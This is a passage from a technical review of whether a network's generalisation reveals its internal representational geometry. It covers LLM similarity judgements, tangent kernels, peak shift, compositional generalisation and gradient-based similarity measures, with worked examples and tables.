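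The resulting space is the one that best explains the choices under this particular rule, and it may or may not resemble the model's activations. Most vision networks can't answer questions, so researchers often compute "choices" from the networks' activations. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, the 20 million choices attributed to a vision network come from the dot products of its activations in the second-to-last layer. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* uses the same kind of rule to score networks against human choices. Computing choices this way makes sense for comparing networks with people, but a space fitted to such choices will resemble the activations because the activations produced them.

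Studies of language models usually collect the models' actual answers. McKnight and Fyshe, in *Characterizing Human and Zero-Shot GPT-3.5 Object-Similarity Judgments*, fitted spaces to answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and from people, and found many similar dimensions. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) extended the approach to 77 models, using 35,000 triplets of everyday concepts for each. *Human and machine perception of material similarities* reports that GPT-4o's judgements of materials agreed with human choices 47% of the time, where chance is 33%. The space fitted to GPT-4o's choices also predicted them better than the human space predicted people's. This suggests that GPT-4o's answers follow a stable pattern, but the study couldn't compare them with GPT-4o's activations, which OpenAI keeps private.

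Ratings can serve the same purpose as choices. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) had several vision-language models rate the similarity of 64,620 pairs of rock photographs from 1 to 9, then applied non-metric scaling to the ratings. After they aligned GPT-4o's eight-dimensional space with the human one, positions correlated at 0.93 on the light-to-dark dimension but only 0.32 on the red-to-green dimension. When they allowed GPT-4o's space ten dimensions before aligning it, the red-to-green correlation rose to 0.80. A researcher who used only the smaller space might have concluded that GPT-4o barely represents this difference in hue, although its ratings contained the information. The study compared the models' ratings with human perception, not with the models' own activations. The activations it used came from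 separate image networks, which served as baselines.

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, checked some spaces against activations. They collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices about 1,854 objects from ChatGPT-3.5, which was given descriptions, and the same number from Google's Gemini Pro Vision, which was given images. A 66-dimensional space predicted 56.7% of ChatGPT's held-out choices and 63.4% of Gemini's. The best achievable figures were about 65% and 74%, because the models' answers sometimes change when a question is repeated.

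Neither company releases its model's weights, so Du and colleagues checked the method on two open models. For 48 objects, they compared similarities based on each model's choices with similarities between its activations. The correlation was 0.55 for Llama 3.1, a text-only model from Meta, and 0.38 for the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model. Du and colleagues conclude that choices are a feasible way to probe closed models, but the weaker correlation for Qwen2-VL is a reason for more caution. Its choices also correlated much better with human judgements (0.70) than its activations did (0.42), so someone who saw only the choices would have overestimated how human-like its activation distances were.

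One possible explanation is that the choices reflect similarity weighted by the model's readout, while an ordinary activation measure counts every difference. The result may also depend on the question asked. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) cites earlier work in which the structure recovered from language models varied with the task, while human structure stayed consistent across cultures. If a model's structure does vary with the task, a space built from one kind of question may not predict its answers to another.

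These judgements also differ from generalisation itself. In experiments by Marjieh and colleagues, people's judgements of similarity and of generalisation agreed only partly, and a language model's may differ too.

### Eight language models and their own activations

*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct comparison. The researchers tested eight open language models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, on 5,000 common English nouns. In a forced-choice task, a model saw a cue word and 16 candidates, and had to pick the two most related to the cue. Each of the remaining nouns appeared as a candidate exactly once over 313 trials per cue. In a free-association task, the model saw only the cue and produced five words, and the researchers repeated this 126 times per cue.

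They then compared the pattern of responses to each pair of cues. "Dog" and "cat" count as similar if the model tends to pick the same words in response to both, even if it never picks one in response to the other. To measure internal similarity, they recorded each noun's activations at every layer after the input stage, subtracted the average activation vector, and computed the cosine for each pair of nouns (the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths). Without the subtraction, all words would have looked alike. They recorded activations for a question about the word's meaning, for the instructions of each of the two tasks, and as an average over 50 ordinary sentences.

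The table shows how well a model's activation similarities correlated with five other sets of similarities, averaged over models, layers and settings. The researchers included FastText and BERT, two older language systems, as baselines.

| Similarities compared with the model's activations | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Activations of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| The model's own forced choices | 0.43 |
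| FastText | 0.20 |
| The model's own free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

Forced choices carry information about internal similarity, but a correlation of 0.43 corresponds to only about 18% of the variation. They are even less accurate at identifying a word's nearest neighbours, recovering on average one of the five words closest to it in the activations. Some of the mismatch is due to noise, because each candidate appeared with each cue only once and its chance of selection depended on the other 15 candidates.

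Free association did worse even though it produced about as many responses per cue. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute this to the open vocabulary. Two cues look similar only if their responses overlap, and when a model can answer with any word, most pairs of cues share few responses or none. A low correlation can therefore mean that the task measures similarity poorly, and doesn't by itself show that the model's behaviour is unrelated to its geometry.

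The match also depended on where and how the researchers recorded the activations. When the input focused on the word, forced choices agreed best with layers about 30% of the way through the network. When the researchers averaged activations over ordinary sentences, the best layers were about 72% of the way through. An outsider could not have worked out from behaviour alone which of these layers it reflected.

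In the top row of the table, other models' activations predicted a model's internal similarities much better than its own choices did, which is awkward for anyone who hopes to study a closed model by questioning it. Part of this advantage may come from measuring the models' activations in the same way, since the correlation was about 0.80 when the models received the same short input and 0.57 with averaged sentences. Still, most of the structure that the choices recovered could be common to language models.

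Schiekiera and colleagues predicted activation similarities for held-out words to isolate what is specific to one model. FastText, BERT and the other models' activations together explained 56.9% of the variation on average. Adding the model's own forced choices and free associations raised this to 58.7%, and nearly all of the gain came from forced choice. For one model, Google's Gemma 2, the gain reached 15.9 percentage points in the averaged-sentence setting. Behaviour can therefore reveal something about an individual model beyond the pattern the models share, but it added little in most of these cases.

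These results are correlations, so they don't show whether the models' choices depend on the measured distances. Some other property of the words, such as how often they occur together in the training text, could explain both the choices and the distances. Schiekiera and colleagues propose a causal test as future work, which would alter particular activations and check whether the model's choices shift as predicted.

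## Why would generalisation follow internal similarity?

In one class of learners, generalisation has to follow internal similarity because the response to any new input is a weighted sum of that input's similarities to the training inputs. We can therefore calculate the responses from the similarities and, under some conditions, infer the similarities from the responses.

### From similarities to a prediction

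The colour network belongs to this class when only its readout learns. Suppose its readout weights start at zero and it has to give certain responses, called targets, to several training patches. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, reduces the error in small steps. Each step adds multiples of the training patches' activation vectors to the readout weights, so the final weights are a sum of these vectors with coefficients a₁, a₂ and so on. The response to a new patch x′ is the dot product of the weights with its activation vector:

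f(x′) = a₁k(x′, x₁) + a₂k(x′, x₂) + …

Here k is the dot product of two activation vectors. It is an example of a kernel, a function that gives each pair of inputs a similarity score from which we can compute a learner's predictions. In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) base their theory of how learners handle new combinations on the same formula.

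The targets determine the coefficients, because the response to each training patch has to equal its target. If K is the table of kernel values between training patches and y is the list of targets, the coefficients are K⁻¹y, and the prediction becomes:

f(x′) = k(x′, X) K⁻¹ y

The term k(x′, X) lists the similarities between the new patch and the training set X. The inverse matrix K⁻¹ corrects for overlap, since similar training patches also affect each other's responses.

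Taylor and Ying turn this into an exercise with handwritten digits. The reader rates how far each of ten digits leans left or right, and a linear readout learns to predict the ratings from a network's activations. Changing one digit's rating then shifts the predictions for new digits. The shift is largest for new digits whose activations have a large dot product with the activations of the re-rated digit.

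With a single training item and a target of 1, the formula reduces to k(x′, x)/k(x, x), so the generalisation gradient is the kernel divided by its value at the trained item. Training on green produces a response to yellow-green of 14/17, or 0.82, as before. Training on yellow-green produces a response to green of 14/13, or 1.08, which is higher than the response to yellow-green itself. The kernel is symmetric, but the two responses differ because green has the longer activation vector.

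An experimenter can use this asymmetry to recover every dot product up to one overall scale. Dividing 14/17 by 14/13 gives 13/17, the ratio of yellow-green's dot product with itself to green's dot product with itself, and the same calculation works for other pairs. The squared Euclidean distance between two patches is the sum of their dot products with themselves minus twice their dot product with each other. For green and yellow-green, this is 17 + 13 − 28 = 2, so the distance is √2, the same as the distance calculated directly from the activations.

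### Peak shift

With two training items, the curve of responses no longer has the shape of the kernel. Suppose inputs lie along a line and the kernel is Gaussian with a width of 1, so that k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2). The learner must respond with +1 at position 0 and −1 at position 1. The kernel value between these positions is 0.61, so the coefficients that produce these responses are +2.54 and −2.54. Both exceed 1 in magnitude because each item's contribution partly cancels the other's.

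| Test position | After the lesson at 0 alone | After both lessons |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| −1 | 0.61 | 1.20 |
| −0.5 | 0.88 | 1.42 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.61 | −1.00 |

The response is about 1.42 at −0.5, compared with 1.00 at the trained position, 0. Moving left from 0 weakens the effect of both lessons, but at first it weakens the negative one faster. Psychologists call this peak shift and have observed it in pigeons rewarded for pecking at one colour but not at a neighbouring one. Someone who read the curve as a plain similarity gradient would wrongly conclude that, for the learner, −0.5 is more similar to 0 than 0 is to itself.

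An experimenter who knows both lessons can still recover the kernel under the modest assumption that similarity depends only on the distance between two positions and fades to zero as that distance grows. If g(d) is the similarity at distance d, the response at position −d is 2.54 × (g(d) − g(d + 1)). Adding the responses at −d, −d − 1, −d − 2 and so on cancels every term except the first, leaving 2.54 × g(d). The responses at 0, −1, −2 and −3 are 1.000, 1.198, 0.316 and 0.027, which add up to 2.541. Those at −0.5, −1.5, −2.5 and −3.5 add up to 2.242. Dividing the second sum by the first gives 0.88, the correct kernel value at a distance of 0.5.

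Without this assumption, the experimenter can restore the old weights and teach each item separately. Neither method helps when the network's weights are fixed and its training data are unknown, because its responses depend on K⁻¹y as well as on the kernel. A different kernel with a different training history could produce the same curve. For instance, a single lesson at about −0.54, where the curve peaks, would produce it if the learner had a suitably lopsided kernel.

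### What one training step spreads

In most networks all the layers learn, and dot products at the last layer are no longer enough to predict the responses. To find the right kernel, we can follow a single step of gradient descent on one input x with target y. Let ∇f(x) be the weight gradient for x. If the error is half the squared difference between output and target, a step with learning rate η changes the weights by:

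Δweights = η (y − f(x)) ∇f(x)

A small change in the weights alters the output for another input x′ by the dot product of that change with ∇f(x′):

Δf(x′) ≈ η (y − f(x)) [∇f(x′) · ∇f(x)]

The dot product in square brackets is the tangent kernel. The learning rate and the error are the same for every test input, so they cancel when we divide the change at x′ by the change at x. This leaves the tangent kernel divided by its value at the trained input. The ratio has the same form as the gradient after a single lesson, but it describes changes in the responses and holds only for small steps.

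The tangent kernel is a sum of parts, one for each layer of weights. Raising the weight from unit i in one layer to unit j in the next changes unit j's input in proportion to unit i's activation. The effect on the output depends on how sensitive the output is to unit j's input. The gradient for that weight is therefore unit i's activation multiplied by this sensitivity. The sensitivities for all the units in a layer form its backpropagated gradient, so called because training computes it backwards from the output.

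Multiplying the gradients for two inputs and adding over all pairs of units gives, for each layer of weights:

(dot product of the activations entering the layer) × (dot product of the backpropagated gradients leaving it)

For ordinary fully connected layers, the whole tangent kernel is the sum of these products. If a network reuses weights at several positions, as convolutional networks do, the kernel also sums the products over pairs of positions.

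An example shows how much the second factor matters. Suppose the layer that produces the colour network's activations now learns along with the readout, and its units are ReLUs, which output zero when their input is negative. The activations entering this layer have a dot product of 10 for green with itself, 9 for green with yellow-green, and 5 for green with red. The backpropagated gradient at each unit is its readout weight if the unit is active and zero otherwise. Green and yellow-green activate the first two units, and red activates the last two.

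The table gives the effect of a small lesson on green, as a share of the change in green's own response.

| What learns, and the starting readout | Change for yellow-green | Change for red |
|---|---|---|
| Readout only, any weights | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| Both layers, readout (0, 3, 0) | 0.89 | 0.43 |
| Both layers, readout (3, 0, 3) | 0.89 | 0.01 |

With readout (0, 3, 0), green and red both influence the output through the middle unit, so their backpropagated gradients are identical. The learning layer contributes 5 × 9 = 45 to their tangent kernel and the readout contributes 1, for a total of 46, compared with 107 for green with itself. With readout (3, 0, 3), green and red influence the output through different units, so their backpropagated gradients have a dot product of zero and only the 1 from the readout remains. Red therefore changes over forty times as much with the first readout as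 with the second, even though the activations are the same in both networks.

So the spread of a lesson reveals the sum of these products, not activation similarity alone. To infer activation similarity, an experimenter has to know something about the other factor, the similarity of the sensitivities. This factor is the same for all inputs when only the readout learns, and also in a linear network, where the sensitivities don't depend on the input. The tangent kernel of a linear network is a weighted sum of the layers' activation dot products, so the experimenter still can't tell from it how much each layer contributes.

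### When training changes the kernel

The tangent kernel depends on the weights, so training can change it. If it barely changes, the network behaves like a kernel learner, and the formula k(x′, X) K⁻¹ y predicts how much each response changes over all of training. Lippl and Stachenfeld cite earlier work showing that this is a good approximation for networks that are very wide or start with large weights. They contrast this kernel regime with the feature-learning regime, in which narrow networks or small starting weights lead to much larger changes in the internal representations.

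In a wide network, many weights contribute to each response, so tiny changes in all of them can add up to a large change in the output. The weight gradients depend on the weights, which have hardly moved, so the kernel stays nearly the same. Large starting weights have a similar effect, which a network with only four weights can illustrate.

Suppose each input has a colour value c, which is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and a shape value s, which is 1 for a circle and −1 for a square. The network computes f = v₁w₁c + v₂w₂s, and its tangent kernel for two inputs is:

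(v₁² + w₁²)cc′ + (v₂² + w₂²)ss′

If all four weights start equal, training on a red circle initially has no effect on the network's response to a red square, because the shared colour and the opposite shape cancel out. We then train the network on all four combinations to raise its response by 1 for red inputs and lower it by 1 for blue ones.

| Starting weights | Colour and shape terms after training | Spread from red circle to red square |
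|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.02 and 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 202 and 200 | 0.005 |

Both networks learned exactly the same change in behaviour. The network with small starting weights now treats two red inputs as almost interchangeable in any further training, while the other still treats colour and shape as about equally important. We couldn't have predicted this difference from the change in their responses alone.

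Feature learning limits what an experimenter can infer from a lesson. A brief lesson reflects the kernel at that moment, but a longer one may alter the kernel it's meant to measure. In Shepard and Kannappan's simulation, for example, earlier training stretched the similarity space and changed how a later lesson spread. Fine-tuning may be less of a problem, since Lippl and Stachenfeld cite evidence that kernel models also describe it accurately under certain conditions. An experimenter can check whether longer training has altered the kernel by repeating the same small lesson before and after it and comparing how the lesson spreads.

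### New combinations of familiar parts

Lippl and Stachenfeld used the fixed-kernel formula to work out how a learner responds to a new combination of a familiar colour and a familiar shape. They assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. For inputs with two components, the kernel then has three values: k₀ when the inputs share nothing, k₁ when they share one component, and k₂ when they are identical.

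A new combination (a, b) is not in the training set, so its similarity to every training item is either k₀ or k₁. The prediction is therefore k₀ times the sum of all the coefficients, plus (k₁ − k₀) times the sum of the coefficients of training items that contain a or b. So although the learner can fit any responses to the training pairs, its prediction for a new pair is always one value for a plus another for b. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that, for any number of components, the prediction is a sum of values, one for each part of the item and each combination of its parts that appeared in training.

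A learner that only adds values for individual items therefore cannot learn some tasks. Suppose A, B and C belong to one hidden group and D, E and F to another, and the learner must output 1 for pairs from the same group and 0 for mixed pairs. Its outputs for (A, B) and (D, E) must have the same total as its outputs for (A, E) and (D, B), because both totals contain the same four values, but the correct totals are 2 and 0. Training on other pairs cannot teach this learner the right answers to all four, although a kernel learner can do the similar task of inferring an order, such as A > C from A > B and B > C.

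Even when adding is the right solution, the learner can get the sum wrong. Lippl and Stachenfeld consider inputs with two symbols that stand for numbers from −4 to 4, where the correct response is the sum. The learner trains on the 17 pairs that contain a zero and is tested on the other 64. Let S be the similarity of two inputs that share one symbol, on a scale where inputs that share nothing score 0 and identical inputs score 1. If S is 0.4, the trained learner correctly answers 3 for (3, 0) and (0, 3), but answers 4 instead of 6 for (3, 3).

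To see why, note that the coefficient of the training pair (3, 0) is 5. The other training pairs with a zero in second place have coefficients that add up to −5, so they contribute −5 × 0.4 = −2 to the response at (3, 0), which leaves the correct 3. The new pair (3, 3) shares one symbol with (3, 0) and one with (0, 3), and gets 5 × 0.4 from each. Part of what the learner knows about 3 is tied to the specific pairs it trained on. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak, and they derive the factor m by which it shrinks every new answer:

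m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

Here p is the number of symbols that the learner saw paired with every other symbol, assuming that these symbols average zero and that the full set of symbols does too. In the example only zero qualifies, so p is 1 and m is 0.67. With three such symbols, m rises to 0.86. If S is exactly 0.5, the representation of a pair consists only of its two parts, and the answers are right. It makes no difference whether the new sums lie inside or outside the range of the training sums.

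The formula can also be used to infer internal similarity from behaviour. When p is 1, S = m/(1 + m), so an experimenter who saw answers shrink to two-thirds (m = 2/3) could infer an internal similarity of 0.4. Few results allow such a direct inference from a behavioural measurement, and this one depends on every assumption in the theory.

Lippl and Stachenfeld tested the predictions on deep networks in which all the layers learned. They used images of handwritten digits placed side by side for convolutional networks, and photographs of everyday objects and animals for residual networks and vision transformers. For the convolutional networks, they also measured S at an intermediate layer, which fell as they moved the digits closer together. As the theory predicts, the networks' answers to new pairs were too small by a roughly constant factor, and they shrank more when the digits were closer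 and when the training set was smaller. The effect of distance was much weaker in vision transformers. With four fully paired symbols, the range of the training sums did make a difference, which the theory doesn't explain.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation across words or images, because the experimenters changed the geometry by moving the digits, and the generalisation changed in the predicted direction. But moving the digits also changes the input, so something other than S could have contributed. Lippl and Stachenfeld found that distance didn't systematically affect performance on familiar pairs, so a general increase in difficulty is an unlikely explanation. They describe the agreement as qualitative, and they did not test large language models.

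Their other main task shows how strongly generalisation can depend on what the training set leaves out. Each input has a context and two features. In one context the first feature determines the correct category, and in the other the second feature does. In the hardest version, the training set leaves out every input whose first feature indicates category 2 and whose second indicates category 1. Of the three remaining feature patterns, two belong to category 1 in the first context and two belong to category 2 in the second. A learner can therefore get two-thirds of the training set right from the context alone and memorise the rest.

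This shortcut gives the wrong answer on every missing input. Kernel learners scored either 0% or 100% on these inputs, depending on how strongly their representations encoded single parts compared with pairs of parts. The deep networks scored below chance in the hardest version and above chance in two easier ones. A learner that scores 0% may still represent the inputs well. It fails because the shortcut is the solution with the smallest weights under its kernel, and the same kernel could support the right answers if the training set were slightly different.

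### Predicting error from measured geometry

If geometry governs generalisation, measurements of a network's activations should predict how well it does on new tasks. In *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2026) derived a formula for this prediction. They consider stimuli that vary in a few underlying properties, called latent variables, such as the size and position of an object. Each task divides the stimuli into two groups, such as large and small objects, by a flat cut through the space of latent variables.

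A simple readout learns each task from p training stimuli with labels of +1 and −1. Its weights are the average of the training activation vectors, each multiplied by its label. The response to a new stimulus is therefore the average of the training labels, weighted by the dot product between the new stimulus and each training stimulus, and its sign is the predicted label. This is the kernel prediction without the correction for overlap. The average error over all possible tasks is:

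E = (1/π) arctan √( π/(2p·c²·PR) + 1/f + 1/s − 1 )

| Symbol | Property of the activations |
|---|---|
| c | How strongly single units correlate with the latent variables overall |
| PR | The participation ratio: how many dimensions the activity effectively spans |
| f | How far different latent variables lie along separate directions, with equal variance |
| s | How far unrelated variation stays out of those directions |

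Increasing any of the four while the others stay the same reduces the error. The first two matter less as the training set grows, because they appear only in the term divided by p. The other two limit how far more training data can reduce the error.

An earlier version by Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2024), under the same title, gives details of a test on artificial networks. They generated stimuli from 40 latent variables, scrambled them with a random network, and trained a second network on 500 tasks. They then trained the simple readout on 300 new stimuli at each layer and tested it on another 700, using 300 new tasks. The formula closely matched the measured errors in both trained and untrained networks.

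The 2026 version adds a harder test on a network that locates 12 points on a mouse's body in photographs. Wakhloo and colleagues treated the points' 24 coordinates as the latent variables. The predicted errors were slightly off, but differences between them accounted for 98.8% of the variation in the measured errors. The formula also accurately predicted errors for recordings from two visual areas of monkeys' brains.

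These results show that a few summary numbers can replace thousands of activations when the readout is simple. The results also depend on knowing which latent variables define the tasks, since three of the four quantities describe how the activations relate to those variables. The formula doesn't show how a network will respond to any particular stimulus.

The best geometry also depends on the amount of training. Suppose one latent variable has a variance of 9 and another a variance of 1. By Wakhloo and colleagues' formula, the best representation gives the first about 6 times as much variance in the activations as the second when p, the number of training examples, is 1, but only 1.14 times as much when p is 100. With few examples, a representation generalises better if it concentrates on the variable that usually matters most. One representation can therefore generalise better than another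 after a few examples but worse after many.

*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* examines whether the geometry of a network's representations can predict failures on categories the network has never seen. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of image network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They varied the learning rate, the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) and weight decay, which penalises large weights. All the networks scored above 99% on the training images and between 88% and 95% on new images from the same categories. The researchers then froze each network and trained a new linear readout on photographs from other categories.

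Networks with similar accuracy on the original categories could differ greatly in accuracy on the new ones. Two measurements of the second-to-last layer, made only with images of the original ten categories, consistently predicted which networks would do better. Effective dimension is roughly the number of directions in which images of the same category differ, counting only variation that matters for telling categories apart. Utility runs from 0 to 1 and approaches 0 when each category collapses to a single point. Networks with low values of both tended to do poorly on new categories. Chou and colleagues suggest that such networks have become too specialised and rely on a small set of features.

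They also applied the two measurements to 20 network designs from a public collection, each available in an older and a newer version. The newer version was always more accurate on ImageNet, the large photograph collection used for training. Where both measurements favoured the same version, the researchers predicted it would do better on nine other image collections. They were right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. They report that choosing the version with higher ImageNet accuracy was right 37% of the time.

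The comparison is less impressive than it looks. The 37% figure is 67 of 180 comparisons, so it apparently covers all 20 designs, while the 126 comparisons cover only the 14 designs for which the measurements yielded a prediction. For 13 of those 14, the prediction was the older version. By the published scores, always choosing the older version would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons, or 67%. On the largest vision transformer, only one of the nine predictions from the measurements was correct.

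The controlled experiments are better evidence, but they have limits too. When Chou and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 networks on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images of the original categories, ordinary accuracy best predicted performance, and the link with geometry didn't hold. Untrained networks also have very high effective dimension but generalise poorly, so high dimension isn't always a good sign. All of these results are correlations, and Chou and colleagues leave to future work experiments that would directly alter the geometry.

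### Why the error does not reveal the geometry

The formulas let us calculate an error from the geometry, but different geometries can give the same error. The table shows two sets of activations that both represent four equally important latent variables.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with latent variables, c | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Participation ratio, PR | 4 | 16 |
| Separation of latent variables, f | 0.80 | 0.95 |
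| Separation from other variation, s | 20 | 4 |
| Error with 10 training stimuli | 36% | 36% |
| Error with 100 training stimuli | 22% | 22% |
| Error with 1,000 training stimuli | 17% | 17% |

Code B spreads its activity over four times as many dimensions as code A, but its units are half as strongly correlated with the latent variables. Since c enters the formula squared, the two differences cancel. The latent variables are also further apart in code B, but more irrelevant variation lies along their directions, and these differences cancel as well.

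Varying the number of training stimuli, p, provides some more information. Rearranging the formula gives tan²(πE) = A/p + B, where A is π/(2c²·PR) and B is 1/f + 1/s − 1. Measuring the error for two training set sizes is enough to solve for A and B. Further sizes or more precise measurements won't separate the four unknowns, because c and PR affect the error only through A, and f and s only through B. Even all four values would not determine the distance between any two particular stimuli.

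Representations can also change between the layers of a single network with little effect on the error. In the 2024 version of their study, Wakhloo and colleagues found that each ReLU step sharply increased the dimension of the activations and reduced their correlation with the latent variables, but usually changed the error very little. Tracking only the error from layer to layer would have missed most of this reorganisation.

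An experimenter can infer far less from an average error than from the separate lessons on each colour, because averaging over tasks and stimuli erases the differences between pairs of stimuli that make up the similarity structure. To recover internal similarity from behaviour, the experimenter needs to know which inputs a lesson affected and by how much, as well as how often the network was wrong.

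## What does further training on a few examples reveal?

Around 2019, several groups began to systematically measure update generalisation, which is how training a network on a few examples changes its outputs on other inputs. They studied image classifiers and small language models, and used the size of these changes to infer which inputs a network represents as similar. The measurement is simple, but training on one input can change the output on another for several reasons, and researchers could not always distinguish between them in the early experiments.

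### Local elasticity

He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, asked how one training step on an input changes a network's output for another input. They call a network locally elastic if the step has a large effect on similar inputs and a gradually weaker effect on less similar ones. Their measure is a ratio:

S(x, x′) = |change in the output for x′| / |change in the output for x|

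Here x is the trained input and x′ is the test input. If a training step on a photograph of a cat raises the output for that photograph by 0.10, for a second cat by 0.06 and for a dog by 0.02, the ratio is 0.6 for the second cat and 0.2 for the dog. For a small step, the ratio is the absolute value of the tangent kernel between the two inputs, divided by the kernel's value for the trained input with itself, so it measures similarity in gradients. The vertical bars discard the direction of the change, so a dog photograph whose output fell by 0.06 would count as equally similar to the trained photograph as one whose output rose by 0.06.

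He and Su first used artificial points arranged along a wavy ring or on boxes. For pairs of points from the same class, they compared the ratio with the distance between the points, measured along the shape. In networks with ReLU units, the correlations were −0.97 and −0.92, so the effect of training on one point shrank very regularly with distance to the other. In linear networks of the same size, the correlations were −0.48 and −0.14.

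An approximate formula, which He and Su derived for a wide two-layer network with random weights, helps to explain the difference:

S(x, x′) ≈ (x·x′ + 1)/(x·x + 1) × (share of the units active for x that are also active for x′)

A linear network has only the first factor. If x is (2, 0) and x′ is (2, 6), that factor is 5/5, or 1, so training on x changes the output for x′ as much as the output for x, although the two points are far apart. In the ReLU network, about 61% of the units that are active for x are also active for x′, so the output for x′ changes only about 0.61 times as much as the output for x.

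The distances in this test belong to the inputs, however, and not to the networks' activations.

He and Su also tested whether the effect of training on one example on the outputs for others could separate categories that the network had never learned to distinguish. In one case, they labelled handwritten 5s and 8s +1 and trained a network to tell them from a set of 3s and 9s labelled −1. After each training step on a 5 or an 8, their algorithm recorded how the outputs for all the 5s and 8s had changed, which filled in one row of a similarity table. It then averaged the two entries for each pair of images and used k-means, a standard clustering method, to sort the images into two groups.

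The table gives the percentage of images grouped correctly, where guessing gives 50%. The rows for lessons use a version of the measure that keeps the direction of each change. The last row is for k-means applied to activations from ResNet-152, a much larger network trained on photographs.

| Basis for the grouping | 5 or 8 | 4 or 9 | 7 or 9 | 5 or 9 | 3 or 5 | 3 or 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
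| Pixels | 50.4 | 54.5 | 55.5 | 56.3 | 69.0 | 76.5 |
| Lessons, two-layer network | 71.0 | 63.8 | 64.6 | 67.8 | 71.5 | 78.8 |
| Lessons, convolutional network | 64.1 | 69.5 | 91.3 | 97.6 | 75.3 | 87.4 |
| Activations of ResNet-152 | 85.2 | 94.2 | 93.1 | 82.0 | 65.8 | 96.0 |

Lessons to the convolutional network did better than the pixels on every pair, so the way they spread carried information about the digits that the labels did not supply. The result for photographs was much weaker. On six pairs of CIFAR-10 categories, the best of four versions of the method reached between 53.5% and 63.0%, and choosing the best version for each pair makes the method look better than it is. The table does not include a comparison with the activations of the network that received the lessons, which would be needed to test an inference about its internal geometry.

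The result also depended on how He and Su measured error. When they trained the two-layer network with cross-entropy, the usual error measure for classifiers, and used the ratio, accuracy on the digits fell to between 50.2% and 55.7%. This is probably because such a network squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1. The same underlying change moves an output of 0.5 about 25 times as far as an output of 0.99, so the ratio partly reflects how confident the network already was about each image.

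In *Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets* (2023), Dan, Mukherjee and colleagues also found the ratio uninformative for classifiers with many categories. They replaced the change in output with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and averaged the new ratio over many pairs of images. The average was clearly larger for pairs from the same category than for pairs from different categories, and it stayed fairly steady during training.

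For networks that predict a number, Dan and colleagues kept the original ratio and found that it rose quickly early in training, then stayed high. Training on an example late therefore affected other inputs more, relative to the trained input, than training on one early did. A researcher who compares two networks at different stages of training could mistake this for a difference in which inputs the networks represent as alike.

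### Similarity from gradients alone

Anyone with access to the weights can compute the overlap between weight gradients directly, without further training. Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021) developed such a measure in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* to explain how a network had become far more accurate than its training data. They had trained the network to align maps of buildings with satellite images, using maps that were themselves badly aligned. After three rounds of training and realigning the maps, the median error had dropped from 18 pixels to 3.5.

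Charpiat and colleagues' explanation is that errors average out across inputs that the network treats as similar. If the same image appeared 100 times with independent errors in its labels, the network could only learn the average label, and the typical error would shrink by a factor of 10. Real images don't repeat exactly, so they needed to know how many other images this network treated as nearly the same. They compared two inputs by taking the gradient of the network's output with respect to its parameters at each input, then computing the cosine between the two gradients, because identical outputs would have been weak evidence of similarity. The cosine is 0 when a small training step on either input leaves the other's output unchanged.

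They also proved that in a network that doesn't reuse weights, if two inputs have exactly the same gradient, then all their useful activations are equal too. An activation is useful if changing it would change the output. Since a researcher can estimate gradient overlap from small lessons, this result comes close to justifying an inference from lessons to internal similarity.

The theorem covers only identical gradients, and even then, activations that don't affect the output can differ. In convolutional networks, which reuse weights at different positions, similar gradients imply only that certain averages over positions are similar. The converse of the theorem is false, because training on one input can fail to generalise to another whose useful activations are identical. For example, when the colour network has readout weights (0, 1, 0), its only useful activation is the same for green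 and red. But if only the readout learns, the gradients for green and red are their whole activation vectors, which have a cosine of 0.06.

Charpiat and colleagues trained networks on an artificial task, learning waves of different frequencies. The estimated number of similar inputs fell in proportion as the frequency rose, which makes sense because a faster wave requires finer distinctions between inputs. For the satellite images, they used the measured similarities to estimate how far the network's predictions should deviate from the average in their neighbourhood. The estimate was 4.4 pixels, reasonably close to the actual median error of 3.5.

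They also looked up the nearest neighbours of individual satellite images. The nearest neighbours of a suburb image by gradient similarity usually had similar buildings and vegetation, while a standard measure based on activation distances often gave worse matches. This was a comparison by eye, and researchers usually take the standard measure from a separate image classifier, so it is weak evidence about how gradients compare with activations in the same network.

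### Stiffness, and the influence of labels

In *Stiffness*, Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019) measured whether a small step that reduces the error on one example also reduces the error on another. If it does, they call the pair stiff. They measure stiffness by either the sign of the dot product of the two error gradients or the cosine of the angle between them. This is a natural measure of whether learning generalises, but it doesn't separate the similarity of the inputs from the agreement of their labels.

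The mixing is easy to see for squared error, where the overlap is:

(f(x₁) − y₁) × (f(x₂) − y₂) × [∇f(x₁)·∇f(x₂)]

Suppose two photographs are almost identical, the network outputs 0 for both, and the targets are 1 and −1. The first two factors are −1 and 1, so the overlap is strongly negative. Training on one photograph increases the error on the other because the network treats them as nearly the same. Someone who read stiffness as internal similarity would conclude that the network treats them as very different.

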